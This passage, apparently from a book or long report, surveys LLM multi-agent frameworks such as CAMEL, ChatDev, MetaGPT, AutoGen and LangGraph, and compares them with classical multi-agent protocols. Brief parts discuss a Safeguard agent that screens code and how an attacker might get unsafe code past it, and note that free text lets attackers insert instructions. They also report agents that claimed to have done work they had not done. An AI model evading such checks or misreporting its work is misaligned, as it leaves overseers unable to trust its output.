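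Persona prompts, which ask a model to answer as a particular sort of person, are an obvious ancestor of role-play between agents, though the link is hard to document. CAMEL cites a 2022 paper by Sanghwan Bae and colleagues on a chatbot with a specified role, but lists it among several methods for creating datasets automatically.

The best-documented source is research on generating training data. In 2022, researchers were looking for cheap ways to produce the pairs of instructions and answers that train a model to follow instructions. Self-Instruct used a partly automatic process, and Unnatural Instructions prompted a model with three examples and then paraphrased what it produced. CAMEL's AI user has to write each message as an "Instruction" with an optional "Input". This format organizes the agents' teamwork, and Li's team say they chose it because it is also the usual structure of such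 training data, so they could use the conversations directly to train other models. They later trained a small model, LLaMA-7B, on them.

### Societies of models

Li and two other CAMEL co-authors also worked on a more ambitious version of the idea, *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023). The paper credits both Minsky and a 2015 proposal by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of its co-authors, in which one neural network learns to question another by sending it strings of numbers. Zhuge and colleagues replace the numbers with ordinary language, so that developers can add or swap members without redesigning the connections between them, and people can read the exchange or join in. Critch and Krueger had called for human-readable machine messages in their Direction 14 to support oversight, whereas Zhuge and colleagues present readability as a gain for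 explainable AI.

Zhuge and colleagues tested different social structures for groups of models. They combined two language models with three models that can interpret images, and had them answer questions about pictures. One language model, the organiser, asks the image models a question, reads their answers and asks another, for a fixed number of rounds. It then summarises the exchange for the second language model, the leader, which picks the final answer. This "monarchy" was right 67.42% of the time, against 60.3% for the best individual model in their comparison. A "democracy", in which the image models could see one another's answers and vote, did worse. Zhuge and colleagues suspect that the image models understood language too poorly to be useful voters.

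The members of that society had different abilities, since the language models could not see the picture. The largest experiment, with 129 members, relied much more on role-play. Copies of ChatGPT posed as artists from 26 movements and as 50 critics from various professions, such as law, to improve a prompt for an image generator. The evaluation was a preliminary look at the pictures, so it gives little reason to think that the characters were worth adding.

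*LLMs Working in Harmony* (Aratchige and Ilmini, 2025) describes a later framework for discussion between several agents that also took its inspiration from Minsky's book. Work on software development borrowed more from CAMEL's prompts than from its philosophy.

### ChatDev's chain of conversations

In July 2023, a group led from Tsinghua University used role-play to imitate a software company. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assigns roles such as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester. It divides the work into three phases with five subtasks in all: design, then writing and completing the code, then reviewing and testing it. *Think-on-Process* (2024) describes ChatDev as having a fourth phase, for documentation.

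Only two agents talk in each subtask, an instructor and an assistant, as in CAMEL. They stop when two successive revisions leave the code unchanged, or after ten rounds. The next phase receives their solution but not their discussion, which keeps the text short enough for the model to handle. Li's team had sketched something similar in an appendix, where a stock trader first makes a plan with a technical lead, who then directs a programmer.

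ChatDev openly borrows from CAMEL. Qian and colleagues say that they use CAMEL's inception prompting to start, sustain and end each conversation, and that it solves the problems of role flipping, repeated instructions and "fake replies". These are three of the four failures described in the CAMEL paper, though "fake" appears to be a misreading or correction of "flake". They also cite CAMEL for the way they built their dataset and compared solutions in pairs, but they do not cite Minsky. Because every conversation in ChatDev runs on the borrowed prompts, CAMEL very probably influenced its design.

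Qian and colleagues let agents reverse roles, which Li's team had tried hard to prevent. Vague instructions often led the assistant to produce code that was incomplete or would not run. In "communicative dehallucination", their remedy, the assistant briefly reverses roles and asks for details, such as the exact name of a library, before it answers. It asks the other agent rather than the person who requested the software.

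The evaluation used 1,200 software requests to compare ChatDev with the single-agent GPT-Engineer and with MetaGPT, whose builders distrusted free conversation between agents. All three used the same version of ChatGPT. The quality score multiplies three numbers: the share of programs without placeholder code, the share that compile and run, and a measure of how closely the code matches the request in meaning. For ChatDev this gives 0.5600 × 0.8800 × 0.8021 = 0.3953, against 0.1523 for MetaGPT and 0.1419 for GPT-Engineer. Most of ChatDev's lead comes from the share of programs that ran, which was only 41% for MetaGPT.

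A program can run, contain no placeholders and resemble the request, and so score well on all three measures, but still do the wrong thing. People preferred ChatDev's programs to MetaGPT's in 88% of comparisons, but GPT-4 preferred them in only 57%. ChatDev also used about three times as much text as GPT-Engineer and took more than nine times as long. Qian and colleagues themselves considered such systems better suited to prototypes than to complex real applications.

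### Do the roles improve the results?

Qian and colleagues reported what seemed to be strong evidence that assigning roles improves agents' work. When they removed the roles from all the agents' system prompts, quality fell from 0.3953 to 0.2212, the largest drop from any single change they tried. Teams with roles scored higher, at 0.2512, even when they were stopped as soon as they had written the first code.

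But the roles included instructions about the work as well as job titles. One told the programmer to prefer graphical interfaces, and without that role the programmer wrote programs that ran only from a command line. Another described a careful reviewer who looks for bugs. Removing the roles also removes these instructions, and one would expect a team with fewer instructions to do worse. A test of the job title alone would keep the instruction to look for bugs and delete only the statement that the agent is a reviewer.

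Research on single models shows a weaker effect from the role title itself. *Principled Personas* (2025) tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that an expert persona usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Giving an agent a name and a life story may therefore make it perform worse.

Dividing work among agents is different from telling each agent what role to play. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from public data, with separate agents for clarifying the question, finding data, analysing it and writing a report. When the researchers removed the analysis agent and left a coordinating agent to fill the gap, the reports lost between 76% and 100% of comparisons with those from the full system, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the analysis step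 matters, but it does not show that the agent has to be told it is an analyst.

ChatDev has since become a standard example of fixed roles, and the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) contrasts it with systems in which roles emerge during the work. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) advises developers to give agents a mission and a protocol but no assigned roles. Among capable models, the choice between a sequential and a shared protocol explained 44% of the variation in quality. This is consistent with the earlier result in CAMEL's appendix, where deleting the rules of the exchange but keeping the roles reduced performance.

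Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test of the roles in *Beyond Division of Labor*. They gave three agents a competition mathematics problem, and in some runs a university-level science problem. In one version, the agents had the roles of planner, executor and reviewer. In the other, all three received the same short prompt, saying only that they were solving the problem together. Both versions used the same model, turn order and maximum number of calls. An evaluator that knew the correct answer judged each submission and gave a hint after a wrong one.

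Without roles, the agents largely stopped dividing the work, and each tended to solve the whole problem. Their first submitted answers were no less accurate, and they recovered from a wrong first answer more often in all five combinations of model and problem set. Teams with roles recovered less often because their reviewer frequently refused to approve an answer, and without approval the team submitted nothing and received no hint. When Yang and colleagues kept the roles but forced one model's team to submit in every round, its recovery rate rose from 19.8% to 61.3% on 400 problems. They classify both of these comparisons as exploratory because they added them after fixing their original plan.

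Their review of earlier work helps explain why the evidence on roles looks so mixed. In one experiment they cite, a planner, executor and critic did no better than a single agent when both had the same number of model calls. CAMEL's evaluation lacked this control. In another, changing only the role label attached to a false claim changed how often a model corrected the claim, by between 23 and 93 percentage points. Labels can evidently change what a model does greatly without improving a team's answers.

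The result about the reviewer depends on an evaluator that has the correct answer and doesn't penalize wrong guesses. The sports club manager has no such evaluator. If her tester holds back a program that prints the wrong ages, she waits longer, and if it approves the program, she has to find the mistake herself.

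## What did the frameworks take from software engineering?

MetaGPT kept CAMEL's idea of giving each agent a role but replaced most of the conversation with documents. Sirui Hong and colleagues wanted their agents to work as people do in a well-run software company. In *MetaGPT*, they compare a chain of chatting models to Chinese whispers, the game in which a sentence gets distorted as players whisper it from one to the next. They also complain of idle chatter, imagining a product manager and an architect who greet each other and ask about lunch.

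### A company that runs on documents

The simulated company has five roles, and a standard operating procedure (SOP) sets the order in which they work.

1. The product manager, which can search the web, turns the user's request into a requirements document. It lists the goals, the competing products and some "user stories", which are short statements of what a user wants to do and why.
2. The architect turns the requirements into a design, which names the files, the data they hold and the functions through which one part of the program calls another.
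3. The project manager divides the design into tasks, one for each file.
4. The engineer writes the code.
5. The quality assurance engineer writes tests and looks for bugs.

Each agent has to write its documents in a set format so that the next agent can find what it needs. The agents post these documents in a shared message pool instead of sending them to one another. Each agent subscribes to the documents relevant to its role and starts work once it has received everything it depends on. The architect, for example, reads the requirements and largely ignores what the quality assurance engineer writes.

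Programmers call this arrangement publish-subscribe, and they use it because a sender doesn't need to know who will read its messages. Hong's team chose it for efficiency. Separate messages between every pair of agents would have complicated the connections, and showing every document to every agent would have given each one too much irrelevant text.

The documents did not guarantee working programs. In the first versions, agents that reviewed the code missed errors, which Hong's team attributes to the models' tendency to make things up. The team then had the engineer agent write and run tests. When a test fails, the engineer compares the error with the requirements, the design and the existing code, and tries again, up to three times. A failed run is better evidence than another model's opinion, but because the engineer writes the tests itself, they may contain the same misunderstanding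 as the program.

An appendix to *MetaGPT* prints the documents from a sample project. The user asks for a drawing program, but the requirements document gives the original request as a colour meter that reports the colour under the mouse. The architect designs a colour meter and notes, under the heading for anything unclear, that the requirement is clear. The test file would also fail as printed, because the line that loads the code it is meant to test is disabled. Hong's team don't mention either problem, and they may have combined documents from two projects. A reader can find both mistakes in a few minutes, which would be much harder in a long chat, but both were published, so the documents are only a safeguard if someone reads them.

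For the idea of SOPs, Hong's team cite the 2001 *Manifesto for Agile Software Development* and books on human teamwork, including *Peopleware*, about managing programmers, and Meredith Belbin's *Team Roles at Work*. The manifesto is an odd choice, because its signatories preferred people talking to each other over fixed processes, and working programs over thorough documentation. MetaGPT is closer to the older "waterfall" method, in which each stage finishes before the next begins. The ordinary division of labour in a software company clearly influenced the design, but the manifesto seems to have been cited without influencing it.

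### How much did the procedure help?

Hong's team tested MetaGPT on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, and on 427 tasks from a similar set called MBPP. With GPT-4 as the model, MetaGPT solved 85.9% of the HumanEval tasks and 87.7% of the MBPP tasks on the first attempt, which the team reported as the best results to date. Running and repairing the code added 4.2 percentage points on HumanEval and 5.4 on MBPP.

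Their main comparison uses OpenAI's figure of 67% for GPT-4 alone on HumanEval. They also ran GPT-4 themselves, five times in each of three set-ups, and reported the results in an appendix. It averaged 72.4% when they used its replies unaltered, and 81.2% when a small program first extracted the code from each reply. Many of its apparent failures were therefore probably correct programs with extra text around them.

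Against that better baseline, MetaGPT's lead falls from 19 points to less than five. Without the 4.2 points from running the code, MetaGPT would score 81.7%, which is within one task of the score from a single call to GPT-4. The two figures may come from slightly different versions of the model, so the match could be partly luck. But on HumanEval the roles, documents and message pool seem to have added very little. That isn't surprising, since each task is to write one short function, which leaves an architect almost nothing to design.

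These results also date from 2023. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported single models that scored above 90% on HumanEval, so one call to a model now scores higher than the whole simulated company did. HumanEval is also no longer useful for comparing strong systems, because most of them solve nearly all of its tasks.

Larger projects should suit a division of labour better. Hong's team wrote 70 project tasks, including games and data tools, and compared several systems on seven of them. People rated how well each program ran, from 1 to 4. MetaGPT's programs averaged 3.75 and needed 0.83 manual corrections on average, while ChatDev's averaged 2.25 and needed 2.5. Qian and colleagues compared the same two systems and found that ChatDev did better.

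Each team's system won that team's own test, which is a good reason to distrust both margins. The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Qian and colleagues ran everything on ChatGPT, while Hong's team used mainly GPT-4. When Hong's team ran MetaGPT on GPT-3.5 for five tasks, its average rating was 2.8, compared with 3.8 on GPT-4. Writing and following long formatted documents may be too difficult for a weaker model.

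Hong's team also tested the system on two tasks with some roles removed. An engineer working alone got the lowest rating, 1.0, and its programs needed ten corrections. With the product manager, architect and project manager added, the rating rose to 4.0 and the corrections fell to 2.5, while the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. Two tasks is a small sample. Each new role also brought a new document, so the gain could come from writing a plan before the code rather than from having separate roles.

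### AutoGen's programmable conversations

Wu and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with AutoGen, released in the same month. They kept the conversation and gave developers ways to program it. MetaGPT was too specialised for their purposes. When they gave it mathematics problems, it began to develop software for them, and in most cases never solved them.

AutoGen's basic component is the "conversable agent", which can receive a message and reply to it. The reply can come from a language model, a tool or a person without any change to the other agents. By default, an agent replies automatically to each message unless a stopping rule applies, so two agents can keep a task going without a third component directing them. The library includes an assistant, which uses a language model, and a user proxy, which asks a person for input or runs the assistant's code and returns the result.

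A developer can steer the conversation in code, for example by limiting the number of automatic replies, or in a prompt, for example by telling the assistant to fix any errors and try again. The program always enforces the limit, while the model usually follows the instruction. Wu and colleagues warn that models don't follow every instruction perfectly, so developers need other mechanisms to catch the exceptions. Developers can also mix the two methods, since code can call a model to make a decision and a model can call a function.

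For conversations among more than two agents, AutoGen has a group-chat manager that repeatedly uses a language model to pick the next speaker, collects that agent's reply and sends it to everyone else. In a small trial on 12 tasks, Wu and colleagues found that picking speakers with a role-play prompt solved more tasks with fewer model calls than using a prompt based on the task alone. A manager like this can react to an unexpected problem, but it may route the same request differently the next time.

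The user proxy lets the developer decide how much a person takes part, from ALWAYS, which requests input at every round, to NEVER. If the person skips a turn, the proxy normally runs any code in the assistant's last message. Wu and colleagues recommend starting with ALWAYS, even for an application that will later run by itself, because it helps developers find bugs and improve the prompts. They suggest considering NEVER once the application works on a small scale. In this advice, the person mostly tests the software, though Wu and colleagues also present human involvement as a way to keep the work on the desired path.

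### A separate agent to check the code

One of AutoGen's sample applications, which answers questions about a supply chain, uses a separate agent to check code before it runs. A user might ask what would happen if one supplier could no longer ship to one coffee roastery. An agent called the Commander passes the question to a Writer, which writes code to work out the answer. The Commander then sends the code to a Safeguard. If the Safeguard finds the code safe, the Commander runs it and asks the Writer to explain the result. If not, the Writer gets the code back with information about the problem.

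To test this arrangement, Wu and colleagues made up 100 coding tasks, half of them safe and half unsafe. They compared the separate Safeguard with a single agent that both wrote the code and judged its safety. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines two quantities:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged programs that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe programs that get flagged. If a checker flags 40 programs, including 32 of the 50 unsafe ones, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.64 and its F1 score is about 0.71. A checker cannot get a high F1 score by flagging everything, because its precision would drop.

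The separate Safeguard raised the F1 score by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo. This is more direct evidence for splitting up work than CAMEL's or MetaGPT's evaluations, since it compares one agent with several on the job that was split off. The larger gain for the weaker model suggests that it had more trouble doing both jobs at once. But the Safeguard also uses an extra model call. Wu and colleagues also wrote the test cases themselves, so someone trying to get dangerous code past the Safeguard might do much better than their unsafe examples did.

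Rebuilding the application in AutoGen also cut its core code from more than 430 lines to 100. Wu and colleagues stress that developers can write, test and maintain each agent separately, which is the usual argument for dividing a large program into modules.

### Why Microsoft rebuilt AutoGen on actors

Microsoft's *New AutoGen Architecture Preview* (2024), published a year after AutoGen's launch, reports that developers found chat between agents intuitive and easy to start with. As they tried more kinds of work, they also wanted predictable workflows with a fixed order. Teams of agents had also proved difficult to debug and to run on a large scale.

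The team redesigned AutoGen from the bottom up, and Microsoft Research announced the new version, 0.4, on 14 January 2025 (Visual Studio Magazine, *Microsoft Revamps Fledgling AutoGen Framework for Agentic AI*, 2025). According to Microsoft's announcement, *AutoGen v0.4*, users had struggled with limited ways to debug and intervene, and had asked for better observability and control. Observability is the ability to tell from outside what a running system is doing.

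The new version uses the actor model, which Carl Hewitt and two colleagues proposed in a 1973 paper on artificial intelligence. An actor is a small program with private data that other actors can't access directly. It can change this data, send messages to other actors and create new actors. Messages are asynchronous, meaning the sender can carry on without waiting for an answer.

In AutoGen 0.4, a central component delivers the messages, a job the agents previously did themselves. Microsoft says this lets developers monitor all the traffic in one place, regardless of who built the agents. Developers can also write agents in different programming languages, run them on different machines, and choose whether they work in a fixed order or respond to events. The old style of group chat is still available in a layer on top, so existing users have less to rewrite.

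Critch and Krueger also wanted people to be able to follow what a group of AI systems is doing and to step in. Microsoft's developers wanted this because customers had complained that their applications were hard to fix.

### LangGraph and the Pregel algorithm

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building applications with language models, also started over after complaints. Campos (2025) recalls in *Building LangGraph* that the original library was easy to start using but hard to customise and scale. He also explains which existing tools the team considered when designing the replacement and why they rejected them.

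They first listed what developers need when real customers use an agent. Agents are slow, so steps should run in parallel where possible and users should see progress as it happens. Long runs are more likely to fail, and an agent that fails in the ninth minute of ten loses most of its work if it has to start again. Developers therefore need a queue that manages retries, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of the work so far. Because no one can predict everything users will ask or how the model will respond, developers also need a record of each run and a way for a person to approve, reject or edit an action before the agent continues.

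Two kinds of existing software came close to what Campos's team needed. Tools such as Apache Airflow run a set of jobs in an order that never returns to an earlier job. Agents often have to go back, for instance when code fails a test and has to return to the coder, so the team ruled these tools out. "Durable execution" engines such as Temporal, which can resume a program after a crash, were a better match, but they couldn't stream output to the user, added a delay between steps and slowed down as the history grew.

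LangGraph instead uses Pregel's method. Google engineers built Pregel to analyse very large networks by splitting the work among many computers, and it follows Leslie Valiant's "bulk synchronous parallel" model of computing. In LangGraph, the developer defines nodes, which are functions that may or may not call a language model. The nodes read from and write to named stores of data called channels. According to LangChain, the program repeats three phases.

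1. Plan: choose the nodes whose channels changed in the last step.
2. Execute: run all of them in parallel, without letting any see what the others are writing.
3. Update: when all have finished, write their results to the channels.

The program stops when it has no more nodes to run or reaches a maximum number of steps.

For example, a planner writes a plan for the sports club's program. A coder and a test writer both subscribe to the plan, so both run in the next step. The test writer finishes in five seconds and the coder in twenty. LangGraph waits for both, then records the program and the tests in a fixed order, regardless of which finished first. An early forerunner of LangGraph had no such method and gave unpredictable results when nodes ran at the same time. The disadvantage of Pregel's method is that every step takes as long as its slowest node.

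In this example the test writer works from the plan and cannot see the program, so it cannot copy the coder's mistakes. A safety researcher might recommend this separation, but LangGraph keeps the nodes apart to stop them from overwriting each other's data. The developer can lose the benefit by running the test writer one step later and letting it read the program.

The ability to pause an agent for human approval came partly from crash recovery. LangGraph saves checkpoints so that an agent can recover from a crash, on another machine if necessary. Campos explains that the same checkpoints let an agent stop on purpose, ask a person a question and continue days or months later. If agents had to keep running while they waited, thousands of programs could be tied up by unanswered questions.

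On the three-level scale of uptake, Pregel influenced LangGraph at the level of design. Campos describes what his team had before, what else they considered and what problem the algorithm solved. A company blog post written two years later may make the team's choices look tidier than they were, but an early release page, PyPI's *langgraph*, already credited Pregel and Apache Beam, a tool for processing large amounts of data. LangChain's *LangGraph overview* repeats both credits and adds that the interface draws on NetworkX, a library for studying networks. The NetworkX influence is easy to see because developers build a LangGraph application with commands named after adding nodes and edges, as they do in NetworkX. What LangGraph took from Beam is less clear, so that credit counts only as a mention.

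Campos also says that his team will ask developers to do extra work only if they get a really valuable feature in return, because developers can always write the code themselves without a framework. A safety measure that made every application slower or harder to write would have had trouble meeting that standard.

### Crews and handoffs

The other well-known toolkits use the same few ideas under different names. LangChain's *LangGraph* (2024) compares three of them. AutoGen presents a group of agents as a conversation, CrewAI as a team, and LangGraph as a graph, with agents as nodes and the connections between them as edges. LangChain also likens the graph to a state machine, a long-established way to describe a program as a set of states with rules for moving between them.

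LangChain gives practical reasons for using several agents. An agent with a few tools is more likely to choose the right one than an agent with dozens, and a developer can improve each agent without breaking the rest. In one of its sample designs, supervisors direct whole teams, each with its own supervisor. This resembles the reporting hierarchy in ARCHES, but LangChain presents it as a way to divide a complicated problem into manageable parts.

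In CrewAI, a developer defines a crew, for example a researcher, a drafter and a reviewer, and gives it a task. The job roles resemble those in MetaGPT and CAMEL, though the resemblance alone doesn't show where CrewAI's builders got the idea. Kothari, writing on the website of a company that sells workflow software, points out that CrewAI's documentation recommends placing crews inside "flows". A flow is a structured program that controls the order of events and calls on a crew for one complex part of the work. Developers can therefore put a fixed procedure around the crew's free teamwork, similar to what AutoGen's users had asked for.

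OpenAI's Swarm and its successor, the Agents SDK, rely on handoffs, which in LangGraph's terms are edges that the current agent chooses to follow. The programming tools that OpenAI credited as inspirations for the Agents SDK are better evidence of how it wanted the library to feel to programmers than of how agents should work together. Microsoft's Agent Framework takes its orchestration patterns from AutoGen.

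### One request, three designs

Suppose the club manager needs her members' ages on 31 August, the date that decides which age group they play in. A girl born on 15 September 2012 is 13 on 31 August 2026 but 14 by 7 October. If the agents lose track of the cut-off and use the current date instead, the program will put her in the wrong team when it runs on 7 October.

In a conversation design like the first AutoGen, the manager's request is the opening message. The coder writes a program that uses the right cut-off date but crashes when a date of birth is missing. The tester reports the crash, and the next six messages deal with it. In one of them, the coder rewrites the program and leaves out the cut-off date. The tester confirms that the crash is gone and writes DONE. The manager would have to read most of the transcript to find where the cut-off date disappeared.

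In an SOP design like MetaGPT, the same mistake would probably happen earlier. The product manager agent writes "calculate each member's age" in the requirements and omits the date. The other roles work from that document, so the design, program and tests all share the omission, and the tests pass. The human manager could spot the omission on the first page if the system paused for her to read it. If the requirements include the date, it is more likely to remain in the program, because the engineer rereads them whenever it repairs the code.

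In a graph design like LangGraph, the developer can put an approval step right after the planner. The program saves its work and stops, and the manager replies the next morning that the plan needs a cut-off date. The coder and the test writer then start from the corrected plan. If the tests fail, a short function counts the attempts and returns the work to the coder, or to the manager after the third failure. LangGraph does not add the approval step by itself, so a developer who left it out would get the same wrong ages as the SOP design, even with a checkpoint saved after every step.

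| Design | To inspect | To test | To restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Read the transcript, which has no marked stages | Run the whole conversation again, perhaps with different speakers | Decide which message to go back to |
| SOP | Read one document per stage | Give one role a fixed document and check what it writes | Begin again from the last correct document |
| Graph | Look at the data saved after each step | Check the routing rules without calling a model | Load a saved checkpoint |

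The restart in the SOP row was harder in practice than the table suggests. Hong's team wrote that people could start, observe and stop MetaGPT with "the highest level of control", but their limitations included a key challenge for users: interrupting an individual agent or choosing where it should start. A document records what an agent has finished, but resuming the work also requires a record of which agents have read the document and what each should do next. LangGraph's checkpoints include that record.

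The graph's disadvantage is that the developer has to draw it in advance. If half the members wrote their birthdays with the month first, one agent in a conversation could raise the problem and another could answer. In the graph, the coder can ask the manager about it only if the developer has provided a route for the question.

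## Did the builders reinvent what multi-agent systems research already had?

Researchers in multi-agent systems have studied how programs should query each other, divide tasks and resolve conflicts since the 1980s. The field has its own textbooks, conferences and software. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that it had partly solved the problems of coordinating AI programs by 2010, and that people now building agents on language models risk reinventing its solutions. Whether he is right depends on the part of the framework.

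### The older tools

Around 1990, the research agency of the US Department of Defense started a project to let intelligent programs exchange knowledge. The researchers concluded that the programs would have to share a notation for facts, a set of agreed definitions for the terms in those facts (an ontology), and a language for messages. Their message language was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. A standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), later produced a more formal successor, FIPA-ACL.

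Both languages rest on an observation by the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle that people perform actions by speaking. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give the example "The window is open", which can inform someone, ask them to close it or warn them about the cold. People can tell which is meant from context, but the programs of the 1990s could not, so every message had to carry a label, called a performative, naming the act. To get a price, a buyer's program would send a message labelled *request*, with the content in the agreed notation. FIPA defined the labels by the sender's beliefs and intentions. For example, an agent may *inform* another of something only if it believes it and intends the other to believe it too.

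Messages therefore had a defined meaning, and a designer could analyse a conversation before any program ran. But the receiver could check only the form of a message, because it had no access to the sender's beliefs. Programmers also had to agree on every term in advance. If one team wrote "cost" and another "price", their agents could not trade.

The contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, assigns tasks by bidding. A manager announces a task, the other agents bid or decline, and the manager awards the task to the best bidder, which commits to doing the work and reporting the result. Each awarded task has one known agent responsible for it, and that agent has offered to do it. But the programmer must give every agent a way to estimate the resources a task would take and give the manager a rule for comparing bids.

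In a blackboard system, the agents are specialist programs that communicate by reading and adding to a shared store of partial results, not by sending each other messages. A control component chooses which specialist runs next. In the 1970s, the speech-understanding program Hearsay-II used this method to combine guesses about sounds, words and grammar. A programmer can add a specialist without rewriting the others, but all of them need a common notation, and someone has to write the control component.

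Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents apply the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning to the inner workings of a single program. Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are the outcomes it could pursue, and intentions are the desires it has committed to. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs, generates options, filters them into intentions, and acts. Botti explains that it keeps an intention from one cycle to the next until it achieves it, finds it impossible, or replaces it with a more important one. An agent collecting missing dates of birth for a sports club would keep sending reminders until it had all the dates, learned that a member had left, or had to deal with something more urgent.

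A BDI agent stores its beliefs and intentions as ordinary data, so a developer can look up why it sent a reminder. But the developer has to write a library of plans, and the agent can do very little when none of them fits the situation.

### Three tasks, assigned twice

Suppose the club manager has three independent jobs to assign: putting 400 dates of birth into one format, writing a program that sorts members into age groups, and drafting a letter to parents. She has three agents, and each can do one job at a time. The table shows how many minutes each agent would need for each job.

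| Job | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 4 | 6 | cannot do it |
| Program | 5 | 12 | cannot do it |
| Letter | 7 | 8 | 3 |

With the contract net, a managing program announces the dates task first. A bids 4 minutes, B bids 6 and C refuses, so A gets the job. A moment later it announces the age-group program. A is busy and C cannot do it, so B wins with a bid of 12 minutes. C then takes the letter. The agents finish everything after 12 minutes.

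They could have finished in six if B had taken the dates and A the program. This simple version of the protocol did not produce that assignment because it awarded the first job before it had any bids for the second. A developer could fix this by collecting all the bids before awarding either job.

The exchange takes 25 short messages, including refusals, rejections and results, and each has a fixed meaning. It also records B's commitment to deliver a program within 12 minutes. If nothing has arrived by the thirteenth minute, the managing program can announce the job again on its own. A few lines of code can check this kind of commitment, but not whether B's program is correct.

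Suppose a language model acts as the manager instead. The developer describes each agent in a sentence, and the club manager types her request in her own words. The model reads all three jobs together, so it may well find the better assignment. It needs only six messages, three to assign the work and three to return it, although they are longer and take more computation. Nobody has to write a cost estimate or agree on a term for "age group". If the club manager also wants the letter in Polish, the model can assign that too, whereas the contract-net agents would all refuse unless a programmer had already defined translation as a task.

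The language model, however, chooses an agent based on the agents' descriptions. It might give the dates to C, which may attempt the job and do it badly, and it could assign the same request differently tomorrow. If B replies that it will write the program now, the framework keeps that sentence in a transcript but doesn't record a commitment with a deadline. CAMEL's agents often replied this way without doing the work. The developer could have the framework store each job with the responsible agent and a due time, but that would rebuild part of the contract net.

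### What the framework papers cite

*CAMEL* cites KQML once, in a sentence on the many ways agents can communicate, alongside Stuart Russell's AI textbook and a 2007 paper by Stefan Poslad on agent protocols. It then calls natural language the most natural form of communication and does not discuss the alternatives further. It also cites Michael Wooldridge's textbook on multi-agent systems as one of two references for the meaning of "cooperative AI".

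CAMEL's prompts nevertheless contain something very like performatives. In KQML's terms, the labels "Instruction" and "Solution:" and the end marker are roughly a request, a reply and a notice of completion. The ban on flipping roles serves the same purpose as a classical protocol's rules about who may send which message. But Li's team took the instruction format from the usual layout of training data, and they wrote the ban after watching their agents swap roles. This suggests that they didn't borrow these features from KQML, though the paper mentions it.

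*MetaGPT* cites "Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development", a 1998 paper by Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, alongside the books on human teamwork to support the claim that well-defined SOPs make work more consistent and accurate. A paper about the pitfalls of building agent software is strange support for a claim about human workplaces, and *MetaGPT* does not connect any of the framework's features with it.

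MetaGPT's message pool closely resembles a blackboard, except that no separate component has to choose which agent runs next. When Hong's team describe the pool, they cite recent language-model systems but no blackboard research.

The builders therefore knew that the older field existed, as did other researchers on language-model agents. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), a survey published the month after MetaGPT, introduces multi-agent systems as an established research area, but it quotes Adam Smith on the division of labour when discussing the advantages of using several agents.

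### The complaint from the classical field

The most detailed complaint is *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Wooldridge, whose work both framework papers cite. The paper argues that much of the new literature adopts the older field's terms but not its principles, and that the agent toolkits of large companies cite only machine-learning research. It also objects that developers train most models alone, to answer users, and then rely on prompts and an orchestrator to make them cooperate.

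Their most concrete criticism concerns timing. In a classical system, agents run independently, so one may send new data while another is still processing earlier data. Standard remedies include storing the new data or telling the sender to wait. Most language-model agents work in a fixed sequence or in parallel batches, which avoids the problem but rules out many realistic situations. La Malfa and colleagues found only 22 works that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous agents. For comparison, they cite a list of more than 1,400 articles on multi-agent systems of language models.

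The count is rough. They don't claim to have checked all 1,400, and their 22 include CAMEL, whose two agents simply take turns. A stricter definition would probably have produced a smaller number and strengthened their case. They are less convincing when they criticise AutoGen for making developers define asynchronous calls one action at a time. They don't discuss that Microsoft had rebuilt AutoGen around asynchronous messages a few months earlier.

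La Malfa and colleagues also object to natural language as the standard medium because it is ambiguous and expensive to generate. They would keep it for unusual situations and use structured messages for routine ones. Other researchers have tried to reduce the expense by pruning the exchanges between agents. One group cut the text by between 28% and 73%, which suggests that teams of agents can do without much of what they write to each other. But the method required expensive training that did not carry over to other tasks.

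Botti complains mainly about vocabulary. He takes IBM's example of "agentic AI", a smart home in which a thermostat, lights and appliances work together to save energy, and points out that researchers have long called this a multi-agent system. A newcomer who searches only for the new term could plausibly miss the older work, but Botti doesn't identify a framework team that lost time on a problem because it had missed a classical solution. He makes a stronger case that the builders renamed old ideas than that the renaming hurt their work.

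### What language models changed

Botti also concedes that the builders' agents have considerable advantages over classical ones. A classical BDI agent can use only the plans in its fixed library, while a language model can take an arbitrary instruction, break it into steps and write the code to carry them out. He adds that development platforms for classical agents improved very slowly, whereas developers now have dozens of platforms to choose from.

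Bădică and colleagues reply most fully to the charge of reinvention. In their example, a buyer's agent built on a language model sends the shop's agent the message "Find out how much item 66A costs!" The message needs no performative or shared ontology, and if "item 66A" is unclear, the shop's agent can send back a question. They describe the result as "a new kind of wheel", more flexible than the old one but with failures that researchers are still exploring.

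The case for leaving out KQML is strong. Its designers needed labels and ontologies because programs could not interpret anything their programmers hadn't defined. Language models can, which largely removed that reason. Builders also had little to gain from compatibility with FIPA's standards, which Bădică and colleagues call a failed attempt at standardisation.

The defence doesn't extend to tools that solved other problems. Two agents that understand English perfectly can still overwrite each other's changes to a file. Classical researchers dealt with this by modelling a shared document as an "artifact", an object with its own rules. An agent could lock a section, and the artifact would then reject changes from other agents. A language-model agent might instead announce that it is about to summarise the meeting notes and rely on the others to leave them alone. Bădică and colleagues expect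 this to work often but stress that nothing guarantees it. They also know of no experiments showing that prompting agents to work together reliably makes them do so.

Free text has also created a security problem. An attacker has much more room to insert instructions into paragraphs that a model reads than into a message to a program that accepts only an item number and a request for its price.

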